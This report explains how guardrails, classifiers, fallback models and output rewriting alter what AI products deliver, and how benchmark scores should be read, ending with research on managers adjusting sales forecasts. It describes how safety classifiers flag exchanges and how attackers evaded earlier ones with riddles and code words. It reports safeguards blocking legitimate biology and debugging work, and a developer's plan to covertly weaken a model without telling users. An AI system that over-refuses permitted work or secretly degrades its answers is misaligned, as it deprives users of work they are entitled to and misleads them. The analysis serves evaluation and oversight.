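# Evaluating AI systems whose outputs are changed by guardrails, filters and rewrites

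## What is a rule layer, and how can it change a model's output?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can answer questions, write software and carry on a conversation. Chatbots and coding assistants, the products most people use, combine such a model with filters that look for dangerous requests, standing instructions that the user never sees, and checks on the finished answer. The response the user receives may therefore differ from what the model wrote, and sometimes the whole response comes from these other components.

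A *rule layer* is anything added around a finished model that can block, replace or change its inputs or outputs. It can be a fixed rule, a person or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless). A *guardrail* is an automated rule layer in an AI product that looks for unsafe or forbidden content. The *base output* is what the model would have produced with no rule layer, and the *delivered output* is what the user receives after every layer has acted. An *override* is a case where the two differ because a layer changed something. These terms also apply to older systems, such as a sales forecast that a computer calculates and a manager then raises.

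Safety training, unlike a rule layer, changes the model itself. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that monitor and control a system in use. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that guardrails leave them unchanged. A refusal that comes from safety training is therefore part of the base output. Such refusals are common enough to matter. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a guardrail called Jev in front of a language model, and the model on its own refused 196 of 970 prompts. Users usually can't tell from the wording of a polite refusal whether the model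 or a guardrail produced it.

### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a component of snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is innocent, but a biology filter may well react to it because it concerns a toxin. Research on this effect led to the blood-pressure drug captopril, an example that the AI developer Anthropic gives in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

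Input filters run first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual order in production: a fixed filter that takes little compute and searches for known character patterns, then a trained classifier that scores the meaning of the text, then checks on business rules and output format. If an input filter blocks the question, the model never runs. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes an input filter for privacy, counts this as an advantage because the system uses no computing power to answer an attack. This also makes the system harder to evaluate, because there is no base output for comparison.

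If the question passes, the operator's software adds hidden instructions to it, usually called the system prompt, which tell the model how to behave in this product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse in some respects than its predecessors, and that changes to the system prompt of the company's chat website largely fixed the problem. A programmer who uses the same model directly, without those instructions, presumably still gets the weaker behaviour.

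A guardrail may also act while the model is writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score for harmfulness. The probe screens every exchange and adds very little computation. Suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate trained classifier. Only the second stage can cause a refusal, so the first can flag exchanges readily, since a false alarm there uses some extra computation but goes unnoticed by the user. The classifiers also judge each answer together with the question that prompted it, because attackers had learned to make models answer in riddles and code words that look harmless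 in isolation.

An output filter can still reject the finished text. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, if the verdict is "block", the system replaces the model's response with a stock refusal. The original, if it is kept, stays on the company's servers.

The last possibility is *fallback*, in which the system hands the flagged request to another, usually weaker, model. According to Anthropic, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the chat applications pass it to the company's latest Opus model and tell the user so, while the main programming interface by default blocks it and returns a reason, though developers can set up a fallback. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that OpenAI's coding tool Codex sends requests with signs of suspicious cyber activity to the less capable GPT-5.2, shows a notice on screen and records the substitute's name in the log.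 After repeated flags, Codex can reroute everything the account sends. OpenAI tells users that its additional checks depend on recent account activity as well as on the request. Two people can therefore type the same sentence into products built on the same model and get answers from different models, because of the product they used or their recent account activity.

### The kinds of change

Blocking and fallback are the most familiar overrides, but there are others, and they differ in how easily a user could notice them.

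| Kind of change | What happens | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Block | A refusal or an error message takes the place of an answer | The refusal, though not always its origin |
| Fallback | Another model answers | Only what a notice or a log discloses |
| Rewriting the request | The model receives different words from those the user typed | Usually nothing |
| Editing the answer | A layer removes or alters part of the model's text | Sometimes a visible gap |
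| Internal steering | A layer alters the model's computation while it runs | Usually nothing |
| Human override | A person rejects or changes the output | Depends on the procedure |

Some guardrails rewrite requests as a defence. Wang and colleagues call these "dynamic" because they scramble or perturb the input, which is meant to break an attack while keeping the meaning of an honest question. Editing the answer is common in privacy protection, where a layer removes names and other personal data before passing the text on. For software agents, which act as well as write, a layer may block an action. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes platform policies that specify which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. Ansari surveyed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production.

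Internal steering is the strangest item in the table, but it has a documented case. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the Fable 5 system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. The methods it named were prompt modification (rewriting the request), steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional or selected weights and leaves the rest unchanged. This last method is also a form of training, but it makes sense to treat it as a rule layer if the operator switches the modification on only for selected requests. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers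 protested, it replaced the scheme with a visible fallback. The revised system card adds that early prototypes had caused repeated failures of reasoning in the model, which suggests that it is hard to weaken one ability without affecting others.

Bengio and colleagues call human override essential in some safety-critical uses. But they note that people are often too slow to intervene, as in a chat service with millions of users, and tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

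### Guardrails make errors of their own

Some rule layers apply fixed rules, but most modern guardrails are trained classifiers, often small language models. Cunningham and colleagues made several of theirs by fine-tuning Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's public models. Such a classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking.

A guardrail can make two kinds of error: a *false positive* is a harmless case that it flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful case that it misses. A false negative produces no override, so it does not appear in a list of interventions. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the total number of harmless cases.

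The *override rate* is the share of all cases in which an override occurs, rightly or wrongly. It depends on the requests at least as much as on the guardrail, so an override rate quoted without its set of requests means very little. In the Jev experiment, a tiered gate blocked any prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.90 or more, let prompts below 0.30 through to the model without further review, and had Jev judge the model's answers to the rest. The model by itself answered 774 of the 970 prompts. Of those 774, the tiered gate would block 481 outright, review 79 and deliver 214 unreviewed, which means overrides on at least about half of all the prompts. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Anthropic's live traffic without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The guardrails differ, but so do the requests, which came from a safety experiment in the first case and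 from ordinary customers in the second.

### Four results of an override

When answers can be marked right or wrong, as on a mathematics test or programming tasks with automatic checks, every override has one of four results.

| | Delivered output right | Delivered output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base output right** | Right stays right: the fallback model also knows the answer | Right becomes wrong: a block or a weaker model loses a correct answer |
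| **Base output wrong** | Wrong becomes right: the change repairs an error | Wrong stays wrong: the change makes no difference to the mark |

Only two of the four move the score. If a test has *N* questions, then

accuracy of delivered output − accuracy of base output = (number of wrong-to-right − number of right-to-wrong) ÷ *N*.

The difference can't be larger than the override rate, which gives a quick check on any claim about how much a safeguard helped or hurt. It can easily be much smaller. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on which a layer overrides 200 answers, spoiling 60 correct ones and repairing 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by four percentage points. Another layer that spoils 40 and repairs none produces the same fall, though it behaves quite differently and would call for a different remedy. (Language models also answer with some randomness, so a single pair of runs can show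 changes that no layer caused.)

The kind of change a rule layer makes limits how it can affect a test result. On a test that marks every refusal as wrong, a block can never turn a wrong answer into a right one. A fallback to a weaker model can, because the weaker model sometimes correctly answers a question that the stronger one misses. On a safety test, where "right" means that the user received nothing harmful, blocking a dangerous answer does turn wrong into right. The same override may therefore lower the score on one test and raise it on another.

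A false positive can occur without a right-to-wrong change. If the filter flags the student's question about venom and the weaker model explains the mechanism correctly, the guardrail has made an error, but a grader would notice no loss in the answer.

### Predictions and decisions

So far, a false alarm and a miss have each counted as one error. That is reasonable for judging a prediction, which only needs to be accurate. But a guardrail also makes a decision, and the right decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

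Suppose a classifier gives a probability *p* that a request is harmful, and suppose the probability can be trusted. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected harm of letting the request through exceeds the expected cost of stopping it, which works out as

*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the guardrail stops any request that is more likely to be harmful than harmless. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1%. The guardrail should then stop requests right at the threshold, even though 99 in 100 of them are harmless. Someone who counted errors would call it terrible, but someone who accepted the 99-to-1 weighting would say it was working correctly. No accuracy figure can settle their disagreement, because it is about how much worse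 a miss is than a false alarm.

Anthropic reasoned similarly about biology. It launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, and says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on rules that describe benign uses in more detail, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. A better classifier could produce that drop by making fewer errors of both kinds, but so could a more lenient threshold, which reduces false positives but misses more harmful content. Anthropic credits better discrimination and says the new version still generally flags harmful content, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't really check. For cybersecurity, Anthropic accepted more false positives. *Redeploying Fable 5* concedes that a new classifier flags harmless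 requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

A low score for a guarded system may thus reflect a deliberate trade-off and be weak evidence about the model inside it. If a system delivers correct answers to 80% of a test, the model may be right 80% of the time with no overrides, or 90% of the time behind a layer that lowers the score by ten points. A single score cannot show both what the model can do and what users get. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but only Fable 5 has the additional safeguards. The system card reports some tests on Mythos 5 to show the underlying capability, and others on Fable 5 to match what the general public experiences. Anthropic kept the two forms for their successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

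## How much of Claude Fable 5's ability reached users through its safeguards?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights as two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In April it had given Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, because it thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release. The public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers send most requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). Another classifier, which replaced the invisible safeguard, covers frontier AI development.

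Anthropic added that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That percentage is an average over all users' sessions, and a virologist may trigger the classifiers in nearly every session while a copywriter may never trigger them.

The name Mythos 5 also covers more than one set of safeguards. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5 only as lacking the classifiers that can decline requests. But according to the launch announcement, Glasswing partners get the model with the cyber safeguards lifted, while selected biology researchers were to get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on.

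### The same tests with and without the classifiers

Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so the new ability at stake is the improvement over it. The part of that improvement that survived the safeguards is

share kept = (Fable 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

A value of 100% means the classifiers did not lower the score on the test, and 0% means a customer would have done just as well with Opus 4.8. The system card that Anthropic (2026) published with the models gives scores for all three on the tests below. In the two SWE-bench tests, the model repairs real software projects. In Terminal-Bench it does tasks at a command line, in OSWorld it operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, and in Toolathlon it does office and data work with many software tools.

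| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Toolathlon | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 100% |

The last two percentages are based on gaps of less than two points, so they mean little on their own. Toolathlon gives some idea of the noise. The two configurations have the same average score on it, but Mythos 5 solved 58.3% of the tasks on all three tries and Fable 5 solved 55.6%, a difference of three tasks out of 108.

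On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. The model attempted each of 89 tasks five times, and in 20.9% of the 445 trials a safety refusal stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so if those trials had been a random fifth of the total, the switch should have lowered the score by only about 1.1 points. The classifiers may react most to the tasks on which Mythos 5 has its largest advantage, or a weaker model may do badly when it takes over half-finished work. The larger drop could also be partly luck, because with this many trials the standard error of the difference may be as large as 2.3 points.

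In cybersecurity, the share of Mythos 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 that reached users falls to roughly zero, and the improvement lost is much larger. On a test that asks for working exploits of known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no Fable 5 scores for the cyber tests in the system card, reasoning that the classifiers fire consistently on them and so Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8.

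That is a plausible inference, but one detail complicates it. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking the engine behind the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average. If Opus 4.8 takes over at that point, it starts from the stronger model's work and might do better than it would alone. The launch announcement describes a different setup, in which the classifiers blocked Fable 5, no other model took over, and Fable 5 made no progress. The same classifiers can therefore give a customer Opus-level results if fallback is switched on and no results if it is off.

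The safeguards also affected some tests unrelated to attacks. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%, but Anthropic gave no figure for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block that category of task. On LAB-Bench FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers, Anthropic measured a decline for Fable 5 and attributed it to classifiers flagging the images rather than to poorer vision. That explanation is probably right, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Without a Mythos 5 score for comparison, an outsider could easily have concluded that the new model was bad at reading charts.

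### Which configuration a published score describes

Most tests in the system card have a score for only one of the two configurations. In general, Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos 5, and outside companies ran theirs on Fable 5. The Legal Agent Benchmark was run on both. Mythos 5 completed 16.9% of the public tasks in Anthropic's run, while Fable 5 completed 13.3% of a held-out set in a run by Harvey, the company behind the test. The gap may have nothing to do with the safeguards, because the tasks and the surrounding software also differed.

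The model names on the scores are not always reliable either. Anthropic reports 67.1% for "Mythos 5" on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning over old US Treasury documents, but ran the test in the production configuration with the safeguard classifiers on. Elsewhere it gives a single score for "Fable/Mythos 5". Two days after the release, it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the card.

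The choice of configuration can also change a comparison with a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos 5 scored 4.6 points higher than that, and Fable 5 scored 0.9 points higher. Someone deciding what to buy in June needed the Fable 5 figure, and a 0.9-point lead is too small to show which model is better.

### Three ways to count a fallback answer

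Outside testers mostly had access only to Fable 5, and they had to decide what to do when another model answered. Let *f* be the share of tasks on which fallback occurred, *u* the accuracy on the untouched tasks and *d* the accuracy on the diverted ones. Then

blended score = (1 − *f*) × *u* + *f* × *d*

refusal-as-failure score = (1 − *f*) × *u*

untouched-only score = *u*.

A blended score counts fallback answers as the named model's own, so it measures what a customer gets with fallback switched on. The refusal-as-failure score measures what a customer gets from the main programming interface by default, without fallback. The untouched-only score comes closest to measuring the model itself, if the untouched tasks resemble the rest.

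Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester with pre-launch access, chose to report the blended score. Fable 5 ranked first on the firm's Intelligence Index with 64.9, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5. The firm recorded fallback on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the blended score was 53%, with fallback on 9% of tasks.

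Even without separate results for the two models, the 53% score limits how accurate Fable 5 could have been on the questions it answered itself. If Opus 4.8 got all of the diverted questions right, Fable 5 was right on (53 − 9) ÷ 91, or 48%, of its own. If Opus 4.8 got them all wrong, the figure is 53 ÷ 91, or 58%. Opus 4.8 scored more than seven points lower on the whole test, so Fable 5's actual figure is probably nearer the middle. Still, even a modest fallback rate of 9% leaves a range of about ten points, which is wide enough to matter.

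The fallback rate depends heavily on the type of work. On GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks such as preparing documents and spreadsheets, Artificial Analysis (2026) saw fallback on only 2% of tasks, so the blended score is very nearly a score for Fable 5 alone.

### A small change in the index and a collapse in science

Vals AI, another independent tester, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a substitute. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports 75.15% on the Vals Index, an overall measure, and notes that the API had refused many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a comparison of the testers' methods in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI published two sets of scores, with the index at 75.14% when fallback answers were used and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

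The effect was much larger than 0.22 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. There, the same change of scoring lowered Fable 5 from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. The difference of 37.62 points consists entirely of correct answers from Opus 4.8, an older model. Those answers make up about 40% (37.62 ÷ 93.18) of all the correct answers in the blended score, so the 93.18% is only partly evidence of what Fable 5 knows about science.

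Both results can be true because an index is a weighted average. A drop on one test lowers the index by the size of the drop times the test's weight. In an index of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, ten of them in biology, a classifier that cut accuracy on those ten from 90% to zero would lower the index by only 0.9 points, even though biologists could no longer use the model for their work.

Judging by the published figures, GPQA is almost certainly not in the Vals Index. Counting refusals as failures can lower a score but never raise one, so no gain elsewhere in the index can have offset the 37.62-point fall on GPQA. GPQA's weight in the index can therefore be at most 0.22 ÷ 37.62, or 0.6%. The index fell by only 0.22 points because it contains very little of the work that the classifiers stop, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure as the overall effect of the safeguards.

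### Were the diverted tasks harder?

The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for software agents, tried to separate Fable 5's results from those of Opus 4.8, which took over when the safeguards diverted a task. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall.

The gap of 5.2 points may not be due to fallback alone, because the classifiers divert tasks by subject. If the biology and security tasks happen to be harder, the pass rate on them would be lower whichever model did the work.

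GPT-5.5's results offer a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder, because Anthropic's classifiers did not affect it. It scored 23.8% on the untouched tasks and 24.0% on all tasks, so it must have passed 24 or 25% of the diverted ones, about the same as the rest. The diverted tasks therefore do not appear to have been harder in general, and the change of model, or the interruption, probably accounts for most of Fable 5's decline. Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8% of the untouched tasks, so the 17.6% pass rate on diverted tasks is close to its usual level.

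There are three reasons to treat this cautiously. Tasks that are easy for GPT-5.5 may be hard for a Claude model. The switch happened mid-task, so some of the diverted results contain work by both models. And the three published figures don't fit the reported refusal rate. A composite of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the evaluators said that Fable 5 refused about 35%, which would have given a composite of 21.0%. Perhaps some refusals did not lead to a switch, or the figures come from different sets of runs.

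Later results from biology show how badly a comparison can go wrong when it uses only the answers that safeguards left untouched. LatchBio, a company that makes biology benchmarks, ran 10,552 trials of Fable 5.1 on the day it came out in September. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks. Refusals depended on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on viruses and antimicrobial resistance, and often refused to interpret human genomes, but it never refused questions about zebrafish or mice, or simple counts of genetic differences. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, the newer Opus model, because so few tasks remained and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty. It instead described individual cases. In one, Fable 5.1 took account of repeated samples from the same people, while Opus 5 treated the samples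 as independent.

Longer tasks are probably also more likely to be refused, because they give a classifier more chances to trigger. In most of LatchBio's benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands, and Fable 5.1 refused all of the long tasks. The tasks that remain untouched are therefore likely to be shorter than average.

Outsiders could avoid the problem if they could run Mythos 5 on both sets of tasks. Anthropic measured the underlying model, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions of Mythos 5 on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as Mythos Preview. The companies that publish the rankings lacked that kind of access, but The Batch still seems to go too far in calling direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities impossible.

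### A test that did not take place

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, published no verified score for Claude Fable 5. Its tests depend on secret questions, because a developer could train a model on any that leaked. ARC Prize therefore requires every company whose model it tests to agree to keep none of the data. Anthropic had decided to keep all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. Although Anthropic promised not to train on the data, ARC Prize declined to send its private questions. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing them over.

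The classifiers played no part in this. A different safeguard kept one of the better-known tests from producing any number, blended or otherwise.

### The withdrawal in June and the return

Fable 5 was withdrawn within days of its launch. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site that relied on other published reports, Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide after the US Commerce Department issued a directive. The directive explains the timing of the suspension but not what worried the department. Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier for the relaunch, which suggests that the concern was cyberattacks. Fable 5 was back in service by August, when Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on biology questions.

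Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran Fable 5 in June and again after the relaunch. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a new score of 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, roughly ten points below the June score. Nearly all of the loss was in one of the test's two parts.

| | June | After the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Integration (connecting software systems) | 61.3% | 59.3% |
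| Observability (finding faults from a running system's data) | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Average of the two | 65.5% | 54.8% |

Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on the same test. Fable 5's lead over it therefore shrank from the 20 points reported in Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) to 9.5 points, so more than half of its improvement over Opus 4.8 on this test no longer reached users.

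Mercor blames the new classifier's false positives. It doesn't say how many tasks were diverted, but the results support its explanation. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks in June and 243 after the relaunch. Weakening the model itself would probably have lowered this score more. Debugging from a system's records resembles a security investigation more than drafting a legal memo does, so a stricter cyber classifier would be more likely to interfere with debugging.

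The launch scores from Artificial Analysis and Vals AI therefore apply to a configuration that is no longer available. A score for "Claude Fable 5" is hard to interpret without a date, because the model had at least four sets of safeguards between June and the end of August: the original, the version without the invisible safeguard, the relaunch with the stricter cyber classifier, and the version with the looser biology classifier.

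### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with Opus 5 as an additional substitute. This time Vals AI published the number of affected tasks on two of its tests, so all three kinds of score can be calculated. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the counts and the first two scores below, and the untouched-only column is calculated from them. The "SRE" in SRE Bench stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

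| Test | Tasks with fallback | Blended | Fallback as failure | Untouched only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

The choice of scoring method matters somewhat on Terminal-Bench, but on SRE Bench it changes the result by a factor of four. None of the three SRE Bench figures is a good estimate of what Fable 5.1 can do. The blended score mostly reflects the substitute models, which took part in three quarters of the tasks. The pass rate on those tasks was 16% (32 of 195). The untouched-only score covers only 67 tasks, of which Fable 5.1 passed 28 (42%).

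The weaker substitutes probably don't explain the fall from 42% to 16% by themselves. When Fable 5.1 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 66 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 63 for Opus 5. The two models may be further apart on this kind of work, and some of the requests may have gone to Opus 4.8. But the diverted tasks were probably also harder, or the handovers disrupted them. The GPT-5.5 figures suggested the opposite for Agents' Last Exam, so whether diverted tasks are harder has to be checked on each test.

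The gap between Fable 5.1 and its substitute, Opus 5, is small. As the substitute improves, a blended score rises even if Fable stays the same, and a false positive reduces answer quality less. This is good for customers, but it makes the main model's progress harder to track.

Scores are also hard to compare over time because the indexes change. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and 62 in September. The firm may have revised the index, or the relaunched product may have done worse, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* later listed Fable 5.1 at 53 and Opus 5 at 51. Both had fallen by about the same amount, which suggests that the index changed rather than either model. Vals AI's index presumably changed too, since the newer Fable 5.1 started at 67.87%, well below its predecessor's 75.15%.

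Fallback rates need the same care because their units differ. Anthropic counted sessions at launch. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 8% of tasks in June, and in September it reported that substitutes supplied about 4% of output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). These figures are not evidence that fallback halved, because one brief refusal can divert a whole task but barely change the share of tokens.

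The refusal rate also depends on the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its commands, even when the model, date and tasks are the same. On SpatialBench-Verified, a set of problems about gene activity in tissue, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in Pi, another harness. Fable 5.1 refused more in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried, whereas Opus 5 had refused more in Claude Code on everything except biosecurity.

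## When have people improved statistical forecasts by adjusting them?

Companies were overriding computer predictions long before AI developers put classifiers around chatbots. In a typical manufacturing firm, software predicts next month's sales of each product, and managers then raise or lower some of the figures. The software's forecast is the base output, and the managers' figure is the delivered output. If the firm keeps both forecasts and the actual sales figures, researchers can check whether each override helped, whereas outside testers of Fable 5 mostly saw only the delivered output.

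### Four British companies

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, a subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. The research team collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and watched the meetings where managers agreed on changes. The software extrapolated from each product's past sales and took no account of coming promotions or price changes, so it was the managers' job to supply that information.

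In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) compared the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each product and period. They had 66,068 sets of these three numbers, covering 1,536 products. The data came from three manufacturers, which forecast a month ahead, and a retailer, which forecast a week ahead.

Managers changed 63% of the forecasts at the drug company, 92% at the food company and 61% at the cleaning-products firm. At the retailer they changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer supplied most of the data, so the share for the whole set is only 19%. Fildes and Goodwin state that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, which can only be true of the manufacturers. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

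The researchers mainly measured error as the gap between forecast and sales, as a percentage of actual sales. They averaged this percentage over many forecasts after trimming the most extreme values.

| Forecasts that managers changed | Number | Error of the software | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
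| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the error by 3.6 percentage points on average. The 3,392 adjustments that lowered a forecast reduced the error by an average of 20.3 points, while the 4,013 that raised one increased the error by an average of 10.5 points.

### Direction and size

Let *s* be the software's forecast, *f* the final forecast and *a* the actual sales. The share of the needed correction that the manager made is

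β = (*f* − *s*) ÷ (*a* − *s*).

*Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* (Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, 2016) uses this ratio, β, to classify adjustments. A value of 1 is a perfect correction. Any value between 0 and 2 reduces the error, so a manager who adjusts in the right direction can go almost twice as far as necessary and still improve the forecast. A negative value means that the manager adjusted in the wrong direction, which always increases the error. Suppose the software predicts 600 units, the manager raises this to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. The needed correction was −20 and the manager's was +50, so β is −2.5 and the error grows from 20 units to 70.

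Of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 34.4% went in the wrong direction and another 32.0% went in the right direction but too far. Of the downward adjustments, 28.3% went in the wrong direction, and nearly half went in the right direction but were too small, which still made the forecast more accurate.

Larger adjustments were right more often. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make a big change only when they have a good reason, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong.

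Fildes and colleagues tested a ban on small adjustments by cancelling the smallest half of the changes in data they had set aside. The manufacturers' error rose from 42.5% to 45.1% on raised forecasts and from 29.8% to 36.0% on lowered ones. Many of the cancelled changes were in the right direction but too small, and the ban removed those along with the harmful ones. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), still reports that smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy. Both findings can be true, since a group of changes may include many harmful ones and still help slightly overall.

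### Would a ban on upward adjustments have helped?

Fildes and Goodwin estimate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept downward ones, judgment would have improved accuracy by over 20 points instead of 3.6. These figures seem to be averages over different sets of forecasts. The 20 points match the gain on the 3,392 lowered forecasts alone, whereas the 3.6 points are an average over all 7,405 raised and lowered forecasts. Averaged over all 7,405, the gain under a ban would have been 3,392 × 20.3 ÷ 7,405, or 9.3 points, which is still more than twice what the managers achieved.

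Even 9.3 points may overstate the case for a ban, because a few very large errors dominate the average. The median error on the forecasts that manufacturers raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. A ban would have prevented some very bad forecasts but also many small improvements.

Percentage errors also exaggerate the harm of raising a forecast. Suppose the software predicts 100 units for each of two products and a manager raises both forecasts to 150. One product sells 50 units and the other 200. The change makes the first error 50 units larger and the second 50 units smaller, so the average error in units stays the same. But as a percentage of actual sales, the first error rises from 100% to 200% while the second falls only from 50% to 25%, so the average rises from 75% to 112.5%.

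In *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010) found this distortion in real data. At one consumer-goods company, upward adjustments left the average percentage error almost unchanged, at 26.0% before and 26.1% after. The researchers then compared each product's errors in units before and after adjustment, and averaged the ratios on a logarithmic scale. On that measure, upward adjustments reduced errors by about 12% and downward ones by about 20%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) later argued in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many common error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments.

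### Information, optimism and noise

Researchers have proposed three main reasons for the pattern. Managers may have information the software lacks, may be too hopeful about sales, and may see meaning in random fluctuations.

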